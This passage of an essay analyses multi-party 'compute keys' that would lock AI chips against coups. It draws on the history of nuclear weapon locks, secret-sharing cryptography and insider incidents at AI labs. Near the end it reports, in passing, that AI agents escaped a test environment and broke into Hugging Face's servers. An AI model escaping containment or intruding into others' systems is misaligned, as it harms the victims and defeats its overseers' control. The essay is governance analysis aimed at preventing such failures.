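Bellovin thinks the generals came to accept the locks because they wanted to place small nuclear weapons near the front line, and the locks made them less afraid that Soviet troops would capture and use the weapons.

The best-known story about these locks concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. Kennedy's 1962 order covered NATO weapons, and the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off deciding on Minuteman until a feasibility report arrived. The missiles eventually got a coded panel, but Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the locks were effectively missing because everyone knew the code was 00000000.

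The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel's eight code switches, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A crew member turned another switch to unlock the missiles. In 1977 the Air Force installed new panels that worked only with a code sent in the launch order, and the checklist of March 1978 includes a step for entering it.

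Blair appears to be right on the most important point, which is that the code, whatever its digits, had been in the same room as the crew. He quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes the change as ending the control centers' independent ability to launch by "removing the launch enable code" from them. For about 15 years, the main technical obstacle to an unauthorized launch was the need for two people to turn their keys.

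The change came about because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. Crews had already been sleeping on duty, against the two-person rule. Now that the command was going to permit this, it needed a technical substitute for the second officer's oversight.

Something similar could easily happen with compute keys. A regulator tired of signing routine licenses might let the AI company keep the regulator's signing key on the company's server. The regulator would still be on the list of keyholders and every license would have a valid signature, but the chief executive would no longer need the regulator's approval. Inspectors would have to check where each key was kept and who could use it, as well as whether the chip required it.

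### Soviet watchers and the bombs at Incirlik

Bellovin's 2004 history reports that the Soviet Union declined the lock technology when the United States offered it in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB security service and a political officer controlled the weapons.

Bellovin mentions this arrangement only briefly, but it should have made a revolt by one general harder than an American launch crew would. The general could give orders to the soldiers but not to the KGB officer, who reported to different superiors. It would not have checked the country's leaders, because all three lines of command ended with them. Keyholders from a regulator, an intelligence agency and a defense ministry could have the same weakness if one president appoints the heads of all three. Watchers also can't protect a captured weapon, since the captors don't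 need their cooperation.

Holifield's fear of a revolt near American weapons nearly came true in July 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. About 50 American bombs were in vaults at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey. Weeks later, Connolly (2016) warned in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Europe* that the base was not designed to withstand a siege and that the locks might not keep intruders out indefinitely. A group that took a bomb away would have more time to work on it. Even if the bomb disabled itself, the group might be able to reuse its nuclear material in a crude weapon.

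As far as is publicly known, nobody tried to take the bombs during the coup attempt, so it did not test the locks. But it showed that the threat Wiesner had found hardest to stop was still present 54 years later. During a crisis with Turkey in 1975, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's contingency plan was to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then remove the weapons. The United States kept bombs at Incirlik after 2016, and Kristensen and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 20 to 30 remained.

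### The code comes down from the president

None of Wiesner's four objectives concerns a president who orders the use of nuclear weapons. The American president alone can give that order and, as Knight-Boyle explains, has no legal duty to consult anyone and can proceed even if every adviser in the room objects. The card the president carries only proves who is speaking. After confirming the president's identity, a command center sends the launch crews a message of about 150 characters that contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

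The lock protects well against a crew acting alone, which doesn't have those codes, but gives no protection against the president, whose order causes the command center to send them. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same point about American safeguards in general, which focus on preventing use before the president has authorized it.

Officers lower down can still refuse, but in the missile force it would take several refusals to stop a launch. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews of two officers. Two crews' votes are enough to launch, so four of the five crews would have to refuse to prevent it. A submarine launch reportedly needs four people to take part, so a single refusal might stop it.

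Former officials think people would intervene earlier. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president asked for a nuclear strike with no crisis under way, he would want to know why. He thought the officer's job would be to ask for more information instead of refusing outright. American service members also have a legal duty to refuse illegal orders. These checks could well matter more than any lock, but they depend on officers whom the president commands and can replace.

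Presidential control was itself meant as a safeguard. Harry Truman, the first president with nuclear weapons, wanted to keep overeager generals from deciding when to use them, and the locks later made it harder for generals to act alone. But in December 1962, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister that there was no logical reason for the president to make that decision, and that "History had given him this power."

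This is a reason for caution about giving a head of government the only key to a country's AI compute. Such a key would help against a rogue engineer or an ambitious general. But if the head of government attempted a self-coup, it would be worse than having no key, because courts, legislators and rival agencies would need that leader's permission to run their own AI systems.

Britain once had a formal say over the president's decision under the Quebec Agreement, but the Atomic Energy Act voided that agreement in 1946. In 1952, Britain and Canada sought a veto over strikes from bases on their territory, but the United States promised Britain only a joint decision in light of the circumstances at the time. NATO's 1962 guidelines provided for consultation "if time permits". An allied compute key would need to be built into the hardware, because a promise to consult leaves the president free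 to decide there is no time.

Relying on one person at the top is also risky because an enemy may kill that person or cut the communication lines. From 1956, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, later including major attacks when they could not reach the president in time. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that one such commander could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents withdrew these permissions, the last apparently in 1992. Compute keyholders will sometimes be unreachable too, and any emergency rule that lets the others proceed without them gives a plotter a reason to make them unreachable.

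### Where the comparison with AI compute breaks down

Nuclear weapons stay locked nearly all the time, and the people with the code hope never to send it, so withholding it on an ordinary day disrupts nothing. AI chips earn money only while they run, so compute keyholders would have to approve thousands of legitimate jobs and still notice the dangerous one. The sleeping Minuteman crews and the all-zero code suggest that people may neglect or bypass a safeguard when its routine becomes tedious and nothing ever goes wrong.

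Constant use does give keyholders more than one chance to refuse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, but keyholders who discover a plot late can still refuse to renew the license for the compute it uses.

The next difference is that people can copy software. Bellovin advises computer security engineers to find the one path that every use must take and block it. A warhead has such a path inside it, but an AI model doesn't, because a stolen copy will run on any suitable chips. The lock therefore has to be on the chips, which a thief can't copy, and on nearly all of them. An unlocked bomb in Greece in 1974 did nothing to unlock bombs elsewhere, but one large data center without locks could run the same model that every locked data center had blocked.

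The difference in ownership may be the hardest to overcome. The US government owned the weapons, employed the custodians and could order the locks with a two-page memorandum, yet some of its weapons in Europe still had no locks 12 years later. Private companies own most AI chips, and the lock may be meant to stop the chief executive of one of those companies.

Companies might accept locks for the same reason the generals did, if the locks let them do something that would otherwise be too risky. For example, a government could let an AI company build a data center in a less reliable country on condition that its chips need outside approval, similar to American control over weapons in Turkey. This would not affect the company's data centers at home, where its chief executive has the most power and the government has less reason to offer such a bargain.

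## Describing who can approve and who can be corrupted together

A government that offered a company such a bargain would have to say which outsiders hold keys and how many of them must agree. The simplest approval rule is a threshold rule, which any k of the n keyholders can satisfy. It works well if the holders are independent, but badly if several of them answer to the same boss.

### Why counting signatures is not enough

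Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to apply a threshold rule to a single secret number, such as a signing key. He began with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, each possible group of five requires a separate lock that nobody in the group can open. The cabinet therefore needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

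Shamir's solution replaces the padlocks with a curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random quadratic whose value at zero is 7, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives the holders its values at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a quadratic, so any three holders can work out the curve and read off its value at zero. Two holders can't, because their two points are consistent with many different secrets. (The real scheme does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which leaves every secret equally likely.)

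In Shamir's main example, a company requires three executives to sign each check, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. He thought threshold rules were ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which describes compute keyholders fairly well. He also suggested giving senior people extra shares. If three shares are needed and the president has three, each vice president two and every other executive one, the president can sign a check alone and a vice president needs only one other executive.

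All of this assumes that accomplices are hard to find. *Consensus Beyond Thresholds*, a 2020 post by cryptobern, a cryptography group at the University of Bern, calls the threshold approach "safety by numbers" and points out that it works only if members fail independently. It also quotes Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, calling independence an "absolutely unrealistic assumption" for computer components.

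Keyholders' chances of being corrupted are probably not independent. Suppose approval requires three of five holders, and each has a 5% chance of being under a plotter's control (an invented figure). If those chances are independent, a plotter controls at least three holders about once in 860 cases. But if three of them work for one chief executive, who has a 5% chance of being the plotter and can dictate all three signatures, a plotter controls enough holders at least once in 20 cases. A threshold treats all parties as identical, as *Distributed protocols with threshold and general trust assumptions* explains, so it can't describe which of them are likely to fail together.

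### Approval rules as lists of groups

A more flexible approach is to list every group whose approval is enough. *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret* (Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, 1993; first presented in 1987) calls this list the access structure, which for compute keys is the approval rule.

The list must be monotone, meaning that if a group can approve, so can any larger group that contains it. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, found it hard to imagine a sensible scheme without this property, since the larger group could always ignore its extra members. Monotonicity also shortens the list, because designers only have to write down the smallest groups that can approve.

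With five holders, there are 7,579 different rules of this kind, excluding the two trivial ones under which the chips always run or never run. Only five of the 7,579 are threshold rules.

The example from here on has five holders. L1 and L2 are officers of an AI lab, G is an agency of the executive branch, A is an allied state, and C is a court in the lab's country. One possible rule requires approval from one officer, G, and either A or C. Its smallest approving groups are L1, G and A; L1, G and C; L2, G and A; and L2, G and C.

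Ito and colleagues proved that a secret can be divided to fit any monotone rule. Benaloh and Leichter found a simpler method that works from a formula made of "and" and "or". The dealer splits the secret into random numbers that add up to it at each "and", and gives every branch the same number at each "or".

For the five holders, suppose the secret is 42 and the dealer keeps only the last two digits of any sum. The dealer could split 42 into 17, 80 and 45, which add up to 142. Both officers get 17, G gets 80, and A and C each get 45. One officer, G and the court can then recover 42. The two officers and G together have only 17 and 80, so to them the secret could still be any number from 0 to 99.

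Whoever reassembles a signing key this way could keep a copy. For licenses, signing jointly or sending the chip separate signatures would avoid that.

Benaloh and Leichter warned that most rules for large groups would require impractically many shares. That shouldn't matter for a handful of keyholders, and even fairly elaborate rules seem manageable. The Bern group's example has 16 members, each responsible for one or two of an organization's four areas. Approval requires three of the four areas, and each of those areas needs its head and two of its four lower-ranking members to approve. The rule has 792 minimal approving groups, but a short formula can describe it. In the Bern group's tests, a system for reaching agreement between computers ran fastest with a plain threshold and second fastest with the layered rule written as a formula.

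Some networks already use rules that go beyond counting. *Monotone Erasure Codes* (Bammert, Cimatti and colleagues, 2026) gives two cryptocurrency systems, the Stellar network and the XRP Ledger, as examples. Stellar uses a hierarchy in which each organization is made up of smaller units.

### Compartments and ranks

In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, written at Sandia, Simmons (1990) described two kinds of rule that he thought real institutions needed. One, the compartmented rule, requires enough approvals from each of several teams. In his example, a treaty allows an action only if two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team agree. If each team had three members, all three Russians and one American still couldn't act, even though four people had agreed.

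A multilevel rule lets a larger number of junior people stand in for senior ones. For instance, two vice presidents or three senior tellers might be able to open a bank vault. Simmons thought one vice president and two tellers should then be able to open it too. Votes can handle this case if each vice president gets three, each teller gets two, and opening the vault requires six.

Compartments seem more useful than ranks for stopping a power grab, because with ranks a plotter can choose whichever level is easiest to capture. Simmons notes in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* that in treaty controls no party can substitute for another. Designers of a compute lock would want the same for the firm, the government and outsiders.

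Ranks do help when an enemy might kill the senior people or cut them off, the problem that led Eisenhower to give some commanders advance permission. Simmons proposed giving each of the twelve officers at a missile battery a piece of the launch code in advance. Even all twelve pieces together would be useless until a superior commander sent one more, after which any two officers could launch. Compute keyholders might similarly have deputies whose keys do nothing until someone activates them. The activator would need at least as much scrutiny as the deputies.

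Designers can require a minimum number of approvals from each compartment, or cap how many approvals from each compartment count. Tassa and Dyn define both versions in *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation*, and both also require a total number of approvals. Minimums prevent a group from leaving out a weak compartment, while maximums keep a strong compartment from dominating.

A more direct way to handle holders who share an employer is to cap how many of their signatures count. If the cap is one, a chief executive gains nothing by having ten employees sign instead of one. The five-holder rule treats the firm, the executive branch and the outsiders as three compartments and requires one signature from each.

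### Which groups could a plotter control?

Designers also need a list of every group of keyholders that a plotter might corrupt, coerce or capture together to obtain dishonest approval. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, recounts that Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer introduced this kind of list in 1997 for computers that carry out joint calculations. They called it an adversary structure.

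This list works in the opposite direction from an approval rule. A plotter who can control three holders can also control any two of them, so designers need to list only the largest groups. For the five holders, a rogue engineer might control L1, the chief executive L1 and L2, and a firm and government acting together L1, L2 and G. Nobody has to know beforehand which of these threats is real, because the rule has to withstand each of them. Fitzi and colleagues note that participants in their setting typically don't know, even afterwards, which group the adversary corrupted.

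The table shows whether various groups could get a license by themselves under three different rules.

| Group | Any three of five | Any four of five | One officer, and G, and either A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2 | No | No | No |
| L1, L2, G | Yes | No | No |
| L1, G, C | Yes | No | Yes |
| G, A, C | Yes | No | No |
| L1, L2, A, C | Yes | Yes | No |

If any three of the five keyholders can approve, the two officers can't run the chips by themselves, but they can if the executive agency joins them. The compartmented rule stops all three because it also requires approval from the ally or the court.

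Designers can't get the same result by giving some holders more votes than others. L1, G and A can approve, but L1, G and L2 can't, so A would need more votes than L2. But L2, G and C can approve, while A, G and C can't, so L2 would also need more votes than A.

Benaloh and Leichter used a similar argument about a secret that either of two pairs of people should be able to recover. In each pair, the person with more votes must have at least half the votes required, so those two people could recover the secret together even though they aren't one of the two intended pairs.

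Four-of-five also stops the trio, and in some ways it is the stronger rule. Suppose a head of government controls both G and the court. That leader needs only one cooperative officer under the compartmented rule, but would also need the other officer or the ally under four-of-five. Four-of-five also still works when any one holder is absent, whereas the compartmented rule makes G a veto holder, whose refusal alone blocks every license. If each holder is independently unreachable one day in a hundred, four-of-five would stall on about 10 days in 10,000 and the compartmented rule on about 102, nearly all because G is unreachable.

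The compartmented rule has advantages too. It needs only three signatures, it still works when one officer and the court are both away, and it stops the firm from winning over the ally and the court and then running the chips without its own government's approval. Whether that last feature is desirable depends on how much the designers trust the government.

### What no approval rule can do

Suppose a chip receives valid signatures from L1, L2 and G, but none from A or C. The firm and the government may be plotting together, and A and C may have refused to sign. Or the job may be harmless, and A and C may be unreachable or holding out for a concession. The chip receives the same signatures in both cases, so it must either run in both or stop in both.

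The same difficulty limits every approval rule. To state the limit exactly, let H be the set of all holders. The designers make a list of corruptible groups, as before, and a second list of withholding groups, whose members might all fail to approve at the same time for any reason. If a group is on either list, so is every smaller group inside it. The designers want a rule that meets two requirements:

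- No corruptible group can approve by itself.
- If all the members of a withholding group are missing, the remaining holders can still approve.

Such a rule exists if and only if no corruptible group Z and withholding group W together include every holder (Z ∪ W ≠ H, where H is the set of all holders).

Suppose first that some Z and W include every holder between them. If W is missing, the remaining holders all belong to Z, and by the second requirement they can approve. Adding members never takes away a group's power to approve, so Z can approve too, which violates the first requirement.

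Now suppose that no such pair exists. Let every group approve unless it is on the corruptible list. This rule is monotone: if a group isn't on the list, no group containing it can be, because the list includes every subgroup of each group on it. The first requirement holds automatically. For the second, take any withholding group W. If the remaining holders were a corruptible group, they and W would together include everyone, which we have ruled out. So the remaining holders aren't on the list, and they can approve.

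The rule in the proof is the most permissive one that works, and designers would rarely want it. Under that rule, if the only large group on the corruptible list were L1, L2 and G, the allied state could run the chips alone. The strictest rule that works requires approval from everyone outside some withholding group. Any monotone rule between the two also meets both requirements.

If a plotter might corrupt any z of the n holders and any w might be missing, a suitable threshold exists only if z + w is less than n. Shamir's recommended scheme has n = 2k − 1 holders and a threshold of k. It survives the loss of any k − 1 pieces and the theft of any k − 1 others, a total of n − 1, which is the most any rule could withstand.

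In the five-holder example, L1, L2 and G are a corruptible group, and A and C are the only other holders. Any rule that stops the trio from approving anything alone therefore lets A and C block everything by refusing together. The compartmented rule and the four-of-five rule both have this weakness.

Adding a second allied state, B, as a holder could allow a rule that stops the trio and still works when A and C are both missing, for instance by accepting approval from the trio and B. But A, B and C could then halt the chips together by withholding approval. The holders outside a corruptible group can always do this, which gives them bargaining power as well as a safeguard.

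The two lists needn't contain the same groups. A thief who copies a holder's signing key can approve with it but can't stop the real holder from approving, so theft adds to the corruptible list only. A holder whose communication line is cut can't approve anything, so cutting the line adds to the withholding list only. Brazitikos and Zikas, in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, similarly distinguish computers that an adversary fully controls from computers whose messages it can only block. They argue that treating the second kind as fully corrupt is overkill and restricts what a system can achieve.

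### When three groups matter

A plotter who controls a holder can usually make that holder refuse as well as approve. If the designers want protection against both, every corruptible group is also a withholding group, and the condition becomes that no two corruptible groups together include every holder. Hirt and Maurer found the same condition for a harder problem, in which computers jointly calculate something from private data and the corrupt ones follow the instructions but pool what they learn. If corrupt computers can also lie, no three corruptible groups may together include every computer.

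Whether that stricter condition is needed depends on what tools the participants have. According to Fitzi and colleagues, the two-group condition is enough even against liars if everyone can broadcast messages and a tiny chance of error is acceptable. *Span Programs and General Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Cramer, Damgård and Maurer, 1997) reaches a similar result by assuming that the adversary can't solve certain hard mathematical problems. The digital signatures on compute licenses already rely on that sort of assumption, so the two-group condition should be the relevant one for a single license.

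When approvals must be consistent with each other, three groups matter, namely any two groups that can each approve a run and the holders who are corrupt. Suppose three holders have agreed to allow only one very large training run this month, and any two of them can approve it. A corrupt holder could sign for one run with the second holder and for a different run with the third. Two runs would then go ahead, even though each honest holder approved only one.

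This trick fails with four holders and a three-of-four rule. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so if only one holder is corrupt, at least one honest holder would have to sign both licenses and would notice the conflict. *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (2025) states the general requirement for computer networks, that any two approving groups must share a member who isn't faulty. According to *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019), a rule that meets this requirement and still works when members are absent exists if and only if no three of the groups that might fail cover all the members between them. If any f of the n members might fail, n must be greater than 3f.

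The compartmented rule for the five holders fails this test. L1, G and A can approve one run while L2, G and C approve another, and G is the only holder in both groups. If G, the executive agency, were dishonest, it could therefore get two licenses while everyone else thought there was one. Under a four-of-five rule, any two approving groups share at least three holders, so G would need two accomplices.

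Designers could also fix this with a public record of licenses, provided that holders always see the latest entry before they sign. Such a record serves much the same purpose as the broadcast channel in Fitzi and colleagues' result. Without it, limits on total compute need more overlap between approving groups than single licenses do.

### Drawing up the list is a political judgment

The proof assumes a list of corruptible groups and can't show whether that list is right. Somebody has to judge whether a court could fall under the president's control, or whether an ally would sign whatever the US government asked it to. The parties to a lock will probably disagree about these judgments, since they concern people and institutions.

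Suppose the firm fears that G and C, as parts of one state, would act together. The government fears that L1, L2 and A would act together, with the ally helping the firm move its business abroad. Each side wants a lock that the group it fears can neither open alone nor keep shut. No such lock exists, because the two groups together include all five holders, and if neither group can run the chips without the other, either can stop them by withholding approval.

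In some computer networks, the participants needn't settle disagreements like this. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) describes "subjective trust assumptions", under which each computer has some freedom to choose whom it trusts. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (2025) explains that a valid system is still possible if the different lists satisfy a more complicated version of the three-group condition. This suits a network in which each computer decides for itself which messages to accept. But a chip has to apply one rule, so the parties would need to agree on a list for it. An allied state might still insist on a different rule for chips on its own territory.

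A list can also go out of date. A president who appoints judges may have no influence over the court when the chips leave the factory but a great deal six years later. If L1, L2, G and C could all be corrupted together, the compartmented rule no longer helps, and neither does four-of-five. Any rule that resists all four must give a veto to the ally, the only party left. Some governments would surely refuse to give a foreign state that much power over their computers, and might be tempted to leave the larger group off the list for that reason.

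The list must include groups that a plotter could deceive as well as those they could threaten. If a plotter could persuade all five holders to sign with a vague request form, the corruptible group includes all five, and no approval rule can stop the plot.

The formula also has to include whoever signs the firmware. If the chip company alone signs it, the company is a sixth holder who can approve by itself, and the firm and the government together would need only its help.

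## Keys held inside the firm: rogue employees and company leaders

The smallest group of corruptible keyholders is one employee acting alone. Giving keys to that person's colleagues is a good defense, and AI companies already use something similar to guard model weights. This defense works much less well against the company's leaders, because the colleagues report to them.

### What two-person approval stops

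Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one working system. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, explain why they need it, and get a second person to approve the request when they make it. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, in which access to weights can require several approvals.

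A thief therefore needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and so does a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. An accomplice is harder to get if the system picks the approver at random than if the thief chooses. Suppose one employee in a thousand would knowingly help with a theft (an invented figure). With a random pick, the thief has a 0.1% chance of getting an accomplice. If the thief can choose among 20 approvers, the chance that at least one would help is about 2%, although sounding them out is risky.

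Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which might give security staff time to catch two people who had approved each other's requests.

These controls do less to stop people from misusing a model where it already runs. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. This access remained available for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody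 took any weights.

If a second employee held a compute key, large jobs would also need approval from two people, so one engineer couldn't secretly start a training run. The key probably wouldn't have stopped the contractors, because their requests would have looked like ordinary traffic on machines that already had a valid license.

### The unauthorized changes to Grok

In 2025, xAI twice blamed unauthorized changes for strange political behavior by its chatbot Grok. In February, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction was in its system prompt, the standing text it receives before each conversation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone.

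In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things. xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

If these accounts are right, a single insider could change what a chatbot told a very large number of people. Software that required a second signature would probably have stopped both changes, whereas a person could skip the review process in place in May. A compute key would have stopped neither, because editing a few sentences of a prompt takes no extra compute. xAI investigated itself and did not name the person behind the May change, so outsiders could not check its account, including whether that person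 had acted alone.

### The insiders Anthropic's security standard left out

Anthropic's 2025 standard covered "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. A sophisticated insider is anyone, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval therefore applies to these same people and gives some protection against them, but Anthropic did not commit to making that protection sufficient.

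Anthropic's policy history (2026) dates this exclusion to May 14, 2025, the same month the company activated the protections. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders."

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a much stricter goal. Once AI can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Meeting this goal would probably require controls that bind everyone up to the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

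Anthropic plans to log all of its own critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including worrying behavior by insiders. This might well catch a rogue engineer, but it would catch a chief executive only if the person who read the alert felt free to act on it.

### Why the same keys fail against leaders

The argument that internal keyholders can't check a company's leaders has four premises:

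1. Leaders appoint and dismiss the keyholders.
2. Leaders control the systems that implement the lock.
3. Leaders decide what the keyholders learn about each job.
4. Leaders may be able to replace reluctant staff with AI.

If a chief executive can use these powers to get every internal signature, requiring more internal signatures adds no protection against that executive.

The premises also reinforce each other. Firing a head of security attracts attention. Changing the software that checks signatures attracts less, but it requires engineers. A leader who misleads the keyholders may not need to do either, and a leader with AI engineers may be able to change the software without persuading any human engineers. Each premise has a serious reply, though, and some of the replies have been tried.

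### Directors who can dismiss the chief executive

A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and independent directors could hold keys themselves. OpenAI's board looked well suited to this in 2023, because it belonged to a nonprofit and owed its duty to a mission rather than shareholders.

On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he quit the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily, but by Sunday night the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.

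On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would come back with a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only director who stayed from the old one.

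Nobody had accused Altman of plotting to seize power, so the episode is only a partial test. After a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had given the staff little explanation, and many employees expected to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Directors with evidence of a coup plot would probably have found more support.

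But they might not have had the evidence. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

A compute key would have given the old board more leverage over those five days, because the board could have let licenses lapse. But if a key belongs to whoever holds the seat, the new directors would have received it. Designers could let each holder keep the key for, say, 60 days after losing the post, or require outsiders to approve the successor. Such a delay would also let a head of security keep the key after being dismissed by the chief executive. However, it would also prevent the company from quickly taking a key away from a holder who had gone rogue.

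### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to put some authority beyond its executives' control. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic gave them power to select and remove a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. The chief executive can't dismiss a trustee, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust is therefore more independent of the executives than of the investors.

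Under the July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They tell the board and the Trust afterward. Since April 2026, the Trust has had the power to request an outside review and to approve or reject the reviewers.

The Trust has something like a veto in one situation. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. The board can amend this rule after consulting the Trust.

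The trustees seem to be among the better candidates to hold a key within the firm's structure, because the chief executive does not directly control them. To use it well, they would need their own technical staff. Otherwise they would judge requests by relying on summaries written by the people they were supposed to check.

### Legal liability for disabling the lock

Chief executives don't usually edit code, so they would need engineers to remove a compute lock. Those engineers might refuse if they were personally liable under the law. For example, if tampering with the lock were a crime, an engineer who obeyed the order would risk prison, and so would have good reason to at least ask for it in writing.

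This reply has some force early in a plot, when the engineer still expects the courts to work normally. Later, if the plotter seems likely to control the prosecutors, refusing can look more dangerous than obeying. The order may also look innocent. An engineer told that the signature server has failed and customers are waiting may think bypassing it is an ordinary repair.

Existing AI law does little to deter a power grab by insiders. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the company pays them. A lock inside the chip would protect against insiders better than the threat of prosecution, provided that outsiders must also approve its firmware.

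### Whistleblowers and the October 2026 dismissals

If leaders control what the keyholders hear, other employees might tell them the truth. Anthropic's policy supports this in several ways. It promises to share final, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, to protect people who report violations of the policy from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Two hundred informed people are much harder to deceive or silence than three keyholders. But the policy guarantees a board member as a recipient only for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, with no matching promise for complaints about the chief executive. (A separate reporting policy adds further channels.)

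A recent dispute at OpenAI shows how contested such protection can be. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) noted reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

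According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

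The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and may have reasons for not publishing what it found. But the company wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. An internal keyholder who asked an outside evaluator about a suspicious job could face the same process, and might decide that signing is safer than asking.

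SB 53 would not clearly help that keyholder. It protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with the relevant authority inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on that list. A keyholder's contract could fill the gap by naming outsiders the holder may always discuss a request with.

### When staff refuse together

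It is much easier for a chief executive to dismiss one keyholder than to dismiss most of the company. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. OpenAI's staff were even more effective in 2023. After the board fired the chief executive, they threatened to leave, which got the decision reversed within about two days. Collective refusal is therefore a strong check on a leader only if employees think the leader is in the wrong, and otherwise it can strongly protect the leader.

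Its strength also depends on how many people the leader needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who learns enough about a plot has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 50 people would then have about an 8% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 77%.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude already writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic did not yet think AI had doubled the speed of its research, so it probably still relies heavily on human researchers, who could refuse to work. But Anthropic's 2025 security report described using Claude to help review routine code changes. If AI eventually both writes and reviews the code, a two-person approval rule may no longer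 ensure that a second person checks each change.

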